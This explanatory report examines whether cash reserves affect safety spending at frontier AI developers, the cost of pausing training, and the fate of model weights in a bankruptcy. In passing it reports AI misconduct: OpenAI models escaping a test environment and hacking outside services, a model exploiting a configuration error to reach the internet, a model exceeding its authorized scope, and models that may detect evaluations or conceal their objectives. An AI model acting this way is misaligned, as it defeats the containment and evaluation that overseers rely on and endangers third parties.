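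*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found a similar pattern in product recalls. US companies with more debt were more likely to have a recall, and their recalls were more serious. Recalls are an imperfect measure of defects because a company must first find a defect, or admit to it. If indebted companies also delay recalls, the study understates how many more defects they have.

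Keeley (1990) tested whether a valuable future business makes firms careful. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* covers large US bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, when new competition was eroding the value of many banks' protected markets. Banks with more valuable businesses held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. This supports the theory, but Keeley measured only the risk of the bank's own failure.

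### Pollution, mining and buyouts

Pollution is a closer parallel to the risk from AI, because most of the people it hurts are neither customers nor staff. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) found that companies short of finance released larger amounts of toxic chemicals, and that emissions fell when events outside the companies' control made money easier to obtain. The effect was larger where regulators and other outsiders watched the companies less closely. If that pattern holds for AI developers, whose safety work few outsiders can check, a shortage of money could harm safety more than it does in the industries economists have studied.

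In 1998 the US Supreme Court strengthened limited liability by making it harder to hold a parent company responsible for pollution by its subsidiaries. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) estimate that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, mainly by investing less in pollution control. The effect is moderate, and it came from a change in who pays for the damage rather than a shortage of cash.

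Mining provides the most useful evidence for a fast-growing developer. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety, but lost production also becomes more expensive, so the mine has more reason to hurry. Charles, Johnson, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines went up when prices rose. Injuries fell when a price change gave a mine's owner more cash without making the mine's own output more valuable.

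Cash made the mines safer, but strong demand made them less safe, and its effect was larger. A developer whose customers want more computing than it has could face the same conflict. It can't use the chips running safety tests to earn money or train the next model, and it gives up the most when business is good.

Debt doesn't always make workplaces more dangerous. Private equity firms usually load the companies they buy with debt, yet *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in injuries after buyouts of listed US companies. The paper suggests that better management, or relief from the stock market's short-term demands, can outweigh the extra debt. But *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised the death rate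 of short-stay patients by about a tenth. Nursing home patients find quality hard to judge, and the government pays much of the bill.

Financially weak firms may also avoid gambles. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies reduced the risk of their investments as they approached financial distress, contrary to risk-shifting theory. The reduction was largest among companies with short-term or bank debt, whose lenders can react quickly. But lenders protect their own money, so they might stop Halyard from betting on an unproven product while pressing it to release a finished model whose main danger is to other people.

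Stock-market pressure can affect safety even at companies that have plenty of money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found more injuries at US companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers seem to have reached the target partly by increasing workloads and cutting discretionary spending. Anthropic now reports its results every quarter, so it could face the same pressure, and a large cash balance would not lower analysts' forecasts.

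### Do these findings apply to AI developers?

Almost all of this evidence concerns harms that happen often enough to count. Companies must report injuries and emissions, and aviation authorities investigate crashes, so an economist can compare hundreds of companies and detect a change of a few percent. No such count exists for the catastrophes people fear from AI. A developer could halve its testing and go years without an accident, then have one that does more harm than every airline crash on record.

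Regulators also limit how much the firms in these studies can cut. An airline in financial distress still has to pass maintenance inspections, so the studies measure differences among firms that all meet minimum standards. AI developers mostly set their own standards and could cut further. But a single well-publicized accident could drive away a developer's customers and bring new regulation, which gives it a reason to be careful that a failing factory may lack.

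Risk-shifting is mainly a problem for firms with large debts, and frontier developers have raised most of their money by selling shares or convertible notes. But their computing contracts make them more like indebted firms. If Halyard goes bankrupt still owing three years of computing payments, its supplier bears much of the loss, so Halyard's shareholders may take bigger risks than its small recorded debt would suggest.

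Safety work also differs between airlines and AI developers. An airline knows which parts to inspect and how often, so it knows how much safety a given budget will buy. A developer can spend heavily on tests that miss the danger, so money helps only if its researchers know how to use it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its models may detect when it is evaluating them, a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge their safety.

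The studies make it plausible that a developer in financial trouble would cut safety work, and the pollution research suggests that weak outside monitoring would make the cuts worse. The studies can't show how large the cuts would be or how much they would raise the chance of a catastrophe.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and money

Anthropic's safety research competes with model development for resources. The company calls safety work "resource-intensive" in its prospectus and, according to Wang and Soni, describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear. But it also tells investors that the market will reward safe AI. If that is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to pay for safety, because it protects the value of its future business. But safety would be an easy place to save money in a bad year if the returns are as uncertain as Anthropic says.

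Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety. In a separate post in September 2026, it said that safety work received about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The Indian Express reports that safety work received 12% of the computing used for research and development done by AI systems.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic's spending on computing for safety work is small next to its cash. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If about two-thirds of that went to research and internal use, and if the July share was typical, safety work used about $360 million of computing in those six months. Anthropic could have doubled that amount for less than 0.3% of the cash and short-term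 investments it held in June.

The 6% excludes safety researchers' salaries, and some safety work needs few chips. Methods that make a model behave well may also be part of its ordinary training, so the share could vary widely depending on what is counted as safety. But a shortage of cash cannot explain why the share was 6% rather than 12%.

Anthropic was short of chips, not money, which is why it bought so much short-term computing in the third quarter. Its safety researchers were therefore competing for chips with paying customers as well as with the teams training new models. Anthropic's situation was more like that of the mines during a price boom than that of an airline near bankruptcy.

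Anthropic is under pressure to release new models because they drive the customer usage that earns it money. Wang and Soni quote the company describing a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The cadence is overlapping because the company is already working on the next model when it releases the last one, so a delay to one can hold up others.

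Anthropic's recent releases fit that description. In September Amodei published an essay calling on developers to improve their models more slowly, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of Opus. On 9 November, the day before it set a price range for its shares, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Observer reports that these are two versions of one model, promoted for their cost and speed, and that only vetted organizations can use Mythos. Releasing a model so soon after a call for restraint shows that Anthropic still had commercial reasons to keep releasing, even with $132 billion in the bank, but it doesn't show that the company skipped any tests.

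For safety work, time may become scarcer than money. Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* links this danger to the company's use of its own models to build their successors, which could also pass on flaws that are hard to detect. In its November amendment, Anthropic said it might "imminently" reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, Rijo reports.

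Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic warns that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could undermine that research, and that its ability to measure misalignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A developer could therefore get less safety from the same safety budget.

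It is also hard to separate spending on safety from spending on capability. Anthropic argues that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, a position that The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls a paradox. The argument has some merit, because researchers cannot study the dangers of advanced models without having them. But it means that a company could spend extra cash on a larger model and still call the spending good for safety.

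thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. If investors and managers believe that, they are in the position of Halyard's owners in the last row of the table, who release early even though they have plenty of capital.

A prospectus is weak evidence of how a company behaves, because lawyers include risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Long lists of risks are common, as Jay Ritter notes in a CBS News report. On the other side, the same prospectus discloses that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had ample cash when it made that disclosure, so the delay is consistent with the idea that reserves help companies afford caution. It is equally possible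 that Anthropic's managers care about security and would have delayed anyway.

### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. This is the clearest public account of a developer failing to give safety researchers resources it had promised them. But OpenAI had by then secured billions of dollars from Microsoft, so the shortfall seems to have had more to do with how it divided its computing power than with how much money it had.

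A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". DeepMind belongs to one of the world's richest companies, so the signatories evidently did not think such incentives affect only companies short of cash.

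Several people who left AI developers in 2026 described different pressures. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, worried that advertising income would give the company reasons to override its own rules. Her concern is the closest to a financial one, since a company with large bills needs new sources of income. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but did not attribute it to a lack of money.

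Former xAI employees told The Verge that safety work there had largely died out. One of them attributed this to Elon Musk's belief that safety amounts to censorship. A larger reserve would do little to protect safety work that a company's owner doesn't want.

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, and some have disputes with their former managers. But they saw decisions that outsiders could not, and their complaints about computing and product deadlines are consistent with what Anthropic tells its investors. The Financial Times reported a similar change in April 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that some evaluators now had days instead of months to examine a model.

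These accounts and the prospectus show that developers feel pressure to favor products over safety. They do not show that low reserves cause this pressure, much of which arose at companies that had recently raised large sums. To measure the effect of reserves, researchers would need to know how a developer's testing time, safety staff and safety computing changed as its cash rose and fell. The surge in Anthropic's cash in the first half of 2026 would make a useful test, but the safety share the company reported covers only one week, after the money had arrived.

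## Could a frontier developer afford to pause?

Anthropic has enough money for a six-month pause that costs it half its revenue, even with the much higher computing bills it faces in 2028. Competition would probably end the pause before the money ran out. Anthropic's safety policy commits it to delay a dangerous model only while it is clearly ahead of its rivals or while they are being careful too. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without waiting for other developers, but each pause lasted two weeks or less and it kept selling its existing models.

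### Anthropic's promise to budget for a pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

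In the policy, Anthropic (2023) also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" or a long delay between training a model and releasing it. During that time, the company would build the missing safeguards, and its partners could keep using the models they already had.

Anthropic did not say how long a pause it would prepare for or how much cash it would keep. A company officer had to tell the board each quarter how well Anthropic was meeting its commitments, so the directors, but not the public, could have learned whether it had enough money. Still, a company that took the promise seriously would have had to check, before signing a large computing contract, whether it could keep paying during a pause.

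Anthropic dropped the promise about finances in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still required the company to pause training if its security wasn't ready, and to write and rehearse procedures for pausing. But the only preparation for the consequences was a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". The policy's list of changes does not mention the deletion. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the first policy's procedural commitments as carrying over into later versions, but the promise about finances did not.

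Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made its commitment to pause depend on what its rivals do.

| Version | When must Anthropic pause or delay? | Must it budget for a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Yes, but with no amount |
| October 2024 | The same, though it may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival is reckless | No |
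| July 2026 | If it has a significant lead, or if its rivals' safeguards are strong and its own are weaker | No |

The closest remaining commitment is that the officer in charge of the policy must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but that freedom is of little use to a company that can't pay its bills during a pause.

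### Stopping training, release or sales

A developer that stops training can keep selling its current models, so its revenue doesn't change at first. It must still pay for the chips it has contracted for, but it can use them for other work. If Anthropic had stopped training in the summer of 2026, when it was short of computing for its customers, it could have used some of its research chips to serve them and rented fewer chips at high short-term prices. A short pause might even have raised its profit at first, but would have reduced it later as rivals released better models.

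If a developer finishes a model and then holds it back, it has already paid for the training and earns nothing from the result. It can keep selling older models, but customers may leave for a rival's newer one. Anthropic's third quarter gives a hint of how fast that happens. thezvi attributes its slower growth partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Revenue still grew 47% in those three months, so customers did not leave en masse. But Anthropic was still releasing new models, so a long delay could cost it far more.

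Withdrawing models from sale is the most expensive option because their revenue stops at once, and the developer saves only the resellers' fees and whatever computing it can cancel. Anthropic designed its 2023 policy to make withdrawals rare. It set its tests to trigger slightly below the capability level that worried it, so that it could stop training before it had a dangerous product to recall. If a model already on sale turned out more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses. The 2024 policy added the option of replacing a withdrawn model with a less capable one, which is cheaper than leaving customers with nothing.

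Anthropic's 2023 promise about its finances covered only a halt to training and a delay in release. The company never promised to keep enough money to survive without any sales.

### How large a reserve would a pause need?

The money needed for a pause depends on its length, the bills the developer can't avoid and the revenue it keeps:

reserve needed = months of pause × (unavoidable monthly payments − monthly revenue kept)

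In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $0.97 billion, so its costs were about $10.6 billion, or $3.54 billion a month. Suppose it had paused for six months, lost half its revenue and been unable to cut any costs. It would have kept $1.93 billion of revenue a month:

6 × ($3.54 billion − $1.93 billion) = $9.7 billion

That is about 7% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June. If it had kept all its customers, it would have needed no reserve, because its revenue could have fallen by 8% before it made a loss. Six months with no revenue would have cost about $21 billion.

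A later pause would require much more money. Anthropic owes its suppliers about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $116 billion a year after that, based on the rough estimate used earlier. The last three rows of the table also include its other cash costs, about $5.6 billion a quarter. "Flat" means that revenue stays at its third-quarter level until the pause begins.

| $ billion | Payments per month | Revenue kept per month (half) | Reserve for six months | Shortfall over six months with no pause |
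|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 | None |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 18 | 1 |
| Year to September 2027, revenue flat | 7.8 | 2.8 | 30 | 13 |
| 2028, revenue flat | 11.5 | 2.8 | 52 | 35 |
| 2028, revenue doubled | 11.5 | 5.7 | 35 | 1 |

If revenue stays flat, Anthropic would need more than five times as much money to get through the same six-month pause in 2028 as in the spring of 2026. But only $17 billion of the $52 billion needed in 2028 would replace revenue lost to the pause. Anthropic would need the other $35 billion to pay for its contracts even if it never paused.

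These are rough figures. Losing half the revenue is an assumption, and a training pause would probably reduce revenue much less in its first six months. The 2026 rows treat accounting costs as cash. Without the $2 billion non-cash donation charge, the third-quarter reserve would be $14 billion. The later rows count the SpaceX contract as unavoidable, although Anthropic could leave it on 90 days' notice. The 2028 rows spread payments evenly because Anthropic's bill for that year alone is not known. They also hold other costs constant, although resellers' fees would rise and fall with sales.

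Losing customers permanently would do more damage to Anthropic's finances than losing revenue during a six-month pause. If its revenue stayed flat and it did not pause, Anthropic's money would last until about the autumn of 2030. A pause in the first half of 2028 that halved its revenue would bring that forward to the summer of 2030 if every customer returned when it ended, or to late 2029 if none of the lost revenue returned.

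A developer that already loses money needs a reserve even if it loses no customers during a pause. OpenAI had costs of about $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. At those rates, if its revenue had halved for six months, it would have had a shortfall of about $13.7 billion, including the $10.5 billion it was already losing. It would have needed investors to keep covering that existing loss during the pause, when they had the most reason to hesitate.

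### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

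OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller-scale training and work on products for customers continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

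The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so for three weeks outsiders could not tell that training had resumed.

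The September pause was useful despite its length. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and the agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. Outsiders can be less sure of its other fixes. An earlier review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, and The Straits Times reports that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

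OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in late September. By the time Anthropic's prospectus came out, thezvi was anticipating version 6.2, so OpenAI may be replacing the model instead of releasing it late. Anthropic's pause was narrower. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

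OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. For scale, Anthropic's accounts show that it spent roughly $6 billion on computing for research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so leaving all of that computing idle for two weeks would have wasted about $460 million. OpenAI's costs could be quite different, and it did not leave all its chips idle. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports a shift of resources toward safety.

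The new safeguards may cost OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. That expense continues after training resumes. Small interruptions are also now routine, because staff must pause a suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false.

The pauses don't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, and investors still bought about $105 billion of its shares in November. But Anthropic had continued to release models. Because neither developer stopped selling its existing models, the pauses of 2026 provide little evidence of how many customers would leave during a pause of six months or a year.

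### Would rivals stop a pause before the money ran out?

Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other developers do, and the reason it gives is competition, not cost. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

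It therefore commits to a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". It will also wait if every rival with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

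Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. If it goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, and Anthropic must explain how competition affected its decision.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is fair, but the exception has grown. In 2023, it covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By 2024, it covered any frontier developer that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. In 2026, competition became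 part of the basic rule.

The history of Anthropic's finances supports its explanation. In 2023, when its revenue was $41 million, it promised to budget for a pause. By June 2026, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments and had dropped the promise. If a lack of money had been the main obstacle, the commitment should have become stronger as the company grew richer. But its computing contracts also grew enormously over those years, which made a pause more expensive. And for a company that didn't want to give up revenue, competition would be a more respectable reason to give.

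Anthropic has enough money to cover its current costs for more than three years without any revenue, but the lead in AI can change within months. According to thezvi, Anthropic clearly had the best model again with Opus 5.5, soon after struggling in the summer. If Anthropic stopped improving its models, rivals would probably overtake it long before it ran short of cash.

A weaker developer could face both limits at about the same time. If Halyard, the invented developer, withdrew its models from sale, its $300 million would run out in the fourth month, perhaps before a rival had caught up. Competition would also eventually reduce the revenue a developer keeps during a pause, as customers move to rivals.

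OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competition argument. It stopped training its most capable models in September without an agreement that others would stop, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during the pause. OpenAI could do this because 11 days set it back very little. It had also just suffered another security failure, so continuing might have looked worse to customers and governments than stopping. Deciding to pause for six months over a danger that outsiders could not see would be much harder.

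A larger reserve would not make a lead last longer. Suppose Halyard is two months ahead of its nearest rival, needs six months to make its next model safe, and follows a rule like Anthropic's. It stops training but keeps selling its current models, and it loses $25 million a month because it must still pay for its computing. After two months the rival catches up and Halyard resumes training, with $250 million left and four months of safety work unfinished. It would have resumed on the same day if it had started with $3 billion.

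The reserve would still let Halyard's managers choose to ignore the lead and finish the safety work without asking investors for money at the worst time. A reserve also weakens one part of Anthropic's argument, that a developer which pauses alone loses its ability to do safety research. With $237 billion and existing products to sell, Anthropic could pay researchers and run tests on its current models for years. But it would be right that some research needs models as advanced as its rivals', which a reserve can't replace.

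Reserves would be more useful if several developers agreed to pause together, or if a government required them to. Customers would have no newer model to switch to, so each developer would keep more of its revenue and need less from its reserve. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic could have joined a training pause without drawing on its reserve, as long as its customers stayed. By 2028, it would face a shortfall of about $35 billion every six months if revenue stayed flat, because it signed its computing contracts expecting growth. Other developers with rising computing bills would have the same problem, and the one with the smallest reserve would be under the most pressure to start training again.

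## What would happen if a frontier developer ran out of money?

A frontier developer that ran out of money would probably find a buyer before it went bankrupt, because richer companies would want its staff and models. If it did go bankrupt, whoever ran it would have a duty to raise money for its creditors, but no clear duty to keep its most dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. The main concern is a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and may be able to remove its safeguards.

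No frontier developer has failed, so the available precedents are smaller companies, a merger between two companies with the same controlling owner, and a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that owned shares in Anthropic.

### Raising money in a hurry

A company short of cash usually turns to investors first. Suppose Halyard waits until it has three months of runway left, and investors who once valued it at $1 billion now think it is worth $200 million. If it raises $300 million at that valuation, the new investors will own 60% of the company. They may also demand a liquidation preference, the right to be paid before other shareholders if the company is sold.

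The new investors would have a preference worth twice their investment, so they would take the first $600 million left after debts. If a buyer later paid $1.3 billion for Halyard, creditors and the new investors would each receive $600 million, leaving $100 million for the founders, staff and earlier investors. Employees paid in shares might leave, including those who protect the weights.

Halyard could borrow instead, but a lender might ask for the weights as collateral. After a default, a secured lender can usually sell collateral without going to court first, so the weights could change hands before any judge or regulator looked at the buyer. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, warns lenders that weights may not fit standard descriptions of collateral, so other creditors might dispute the lender's claim.

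A lender can suddenly end a company's search for funding, as happened at Builder.ai. The London company sold tools for building apps and was once worth more than $1 billion. In May 2025, according to press reports, a lender took about $37 million from its accounts, leaving about $5 million. Builder.ai announced its insolvency that month, and its American parent entered bankruptcy in June.

The Builder.ai case is a poor precedent for what would happen to a frontier model. Baker Donelson explains that the case mostly concerned allegations of fraud and exaggerated claims about the company's AI, so it settled little about how courts will treat model weights.

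### Selling to a richer company

xAI found a richer owner in February 2026, when SpaceX bought it. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, a Reuters report. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, though some executives could take cash instead. Paying mostly in shares let SpaceX keep its cash for xAI's bills.

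Those bills were large. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes the social network X, had revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). ION Analytics calculates that for every dollar of revenue, xAI lost $3.00 and spent another $9.40 on equipment and other long-term assets. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion that quarter. At that rate the cash would have run out in just over five months, but SpaceX listed its shares and had $94 billion by mid-year.

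The merger kept xAI's models, staff and computers together, so nobody had to find a new custodian for the weights. But xAI was not bankrupt, and Elon Musk controlled both companies. An independent buyer would have bargained harder and might have refused to take on xAI's losses.

Commenters on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a forum post written when Anthropic and OpenAI were much smaller, expected Microsoft to absorb OpenAI if it failed. That would be harder now. A company that bought all of Anthropic would take on its $900.9 billion of commitments, and the few companies that could afford to are mostly its competitors or suppliers. Competition authorities might object, although US merger law makes an exception for a failing company that can't reorganize and has no buyer that poses less risk to competition.

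A competitor can also hire a developer's staff without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI and most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models. Amazon made a similar deal with the startup Adept that year, and Google made one with Character.AI.

These deals rescue the people and much of their knowledge, but the original company keeps the weights with fewer staff to protect them. The risk was small at Inflection, because better models soon overtook its own. It would be much greater at a company with one of the world's most capable models.

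### Inside a US bankruptcy

Suppose Halyard finds neither an investor nor a buyer and files under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it restructures or sells itself. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which requires creditors to immediately stop suing Halyard, seizing its property and demanding payment of old debts. Regulators can still enforce safety laws. Suppliers generally can't cancel contracts just because Halyard has filed, but Halyard must pay for the computing it uses from then on.

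Halyard's managers normally stay in charge, but they must act for the benefit of creditors and get the judge's approval for anything outside ordinary business. The judge can replace them with a trustee if they have committed fraud or badly mismanaged the company. Under Chapter 7, which Builder.ai's parent used, a trustee takes over at the start, usually closes the business and sells its assets. These trustees are often lawyers or accountants, and few of them know how to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

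Halyard would need another loan to pay its staff during the case. The new lender gets its money back before most older creditors do and usually sets a detailed budget and a deadline for selling the company. Security and safety monitoring would continue only if that budget covered them.

Halyard could also reject its computing contract and stop paying, even if the contract had three years left at $600 million a year. The supplier would have a claim for its losses, but it would have to share whatever was left with the other unsecured creditors, those with no collateral.

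The judge would then oversee a sale under section 363 of the code. Typically one bidder sets a minimum price, others try to beat it at auction, and the judge approves the "highest or otherwise best" offer. The table compares two bids for Halyard's weights and software after Halyard has sold its servers for $180 million and given that money to the bank. It assumes the computing supplier can rent the chips to someone else at half the original price.

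| $ million | Careful buyer | Higher bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining cash and customers' bills | 120 | 120 |
| Price of weights and software | 200 | 300 |
| Court and advisers' costs | −50 | −50 |
| **Left for unsecured creditors** | **270** | **370** |
| Unsecured claims: bank 320, supplier 900, other bills 100 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Creditors receive per dollar owed | 20 cents | 28 cents |

Most creditors would prefer the higher bid, even if that buyer had much weaker security. The word "best" gives the judge some room to choose the careful buyer, for example because its payment is more certain, but Halyard's managers would have to justify giving up $100 million that belongs to creditors. If Halyard were a public benefit corporation, its managers could point to its mission. Courts have rarely had to decide how much a mission counts when creditors are losing most of their money.

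Weights are also easy to copy, so Halyard could license the same weights to five buyers, whereas a bankrupt airline can sell a plane only once. Each extra copy would reduce the price of the others, but Halyard might still raise more in total than it would from a single buyer. Each buyer's systems would also be another place from which someone could steal the model.

### Who could buy the weights?

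A federal committee, CFIUS, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, including bankrupt ones, and the president can block them. In 2013 CFIUS let the Chinese company Wanxiang buy most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker, while an American company bought A123's military business. CFIUS might treat a frontier developer more strictly, but a foreign company that bought only a license to the weights could argue that it was not buying a business.

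Export law also leaves a gap. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced it would rescind the rule. Other rules still restrict deals with sanctioned buyers. The government could probably stop a sale to a Chinese state company, but an American startup with poor security might need only the bankruptcy judge's approval to buy the weights.

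When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, it owned a large stake in Anthropic that it had bought for about $500 million. Its new managers sold the stake in 2024, with the bankruptcy court's approval, for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company linked to Abu Dhabi's state investment fund Mubadala, and Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

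The FTX sale is a good precedent for how managers carry out their duty to creditors. FTX's managers sold its Anthropic shares for cash as soon as they reasonably could, although the shares would probably have been worth many times more by the time Anthropic listed. The sale is a weak precedent for selling model weights, because FTX's non-voting shares gave buyers no access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic was also a healthy company that could object to a buyer, whereas its managers would be the sellers if Anthropic itself were bankrupt.

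Copyright might deter some buyers. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* explains that a court-approved sale can free a buyer from many of the old company's liabilities, but may not protect the buyer if its own use of the model infringes copyright. Many licenses for training data also let the data's owner object to a transfer or try to end the license in bankruptcy, and courts have not decided whether a model is still lawful to use after its license ends. A cautious company might lower its offer because of this risk, but a buyer planning to use the weights in secret would care much less.

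### Security staff, customer data and running services

Halyard's security engineers could find other jobs long before the sale closed. Bankruptcy law gives unpaid wages priority only up to $17,150 per employee and restricts bonuses meant to keep executives from leaving. A judge can approve reasonable bonuses for other staff, but someone has to request them, and the money effectively comes from creditors.

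Creditors have one financial reason to pay for security. Baker Donelson notes that model weights usually have legal protection only as trade secrets, and that this protection requires the company to take reasonable steps to keep them secret. A company that dismissed its security team could lose that protection, making the weights less valuable. But measures a court considers reasonable might be far from enough to stop a government's hackers.

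Safety monitoring is easier to cut. A manager could lower the computing bill by switching much of it off without customers noticing. Closing the whole service would at least prevent misuse through it, but someone would still have to guard the weights.

Customers' personal data gets more protection. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, the law provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Spencer Fane points out that the ombudsman can't veto a sale. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the court held that state privacy laws still applied and eventually approved a sale to a nonprofit connected with the company's founder. No equivalent official advises the court on whether a buyer can safely hold a dangerous model.

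Spencer Fane also describes a market for bankrupt companies' internal messages, code archives and records of human feedback, which other developers want as training data. At a frontier developer, those files could reveal ways around the model's safeguards, unfixed security flaws and methods for training the next model. Selling the files could be dangerous even if the weights stayed secure.

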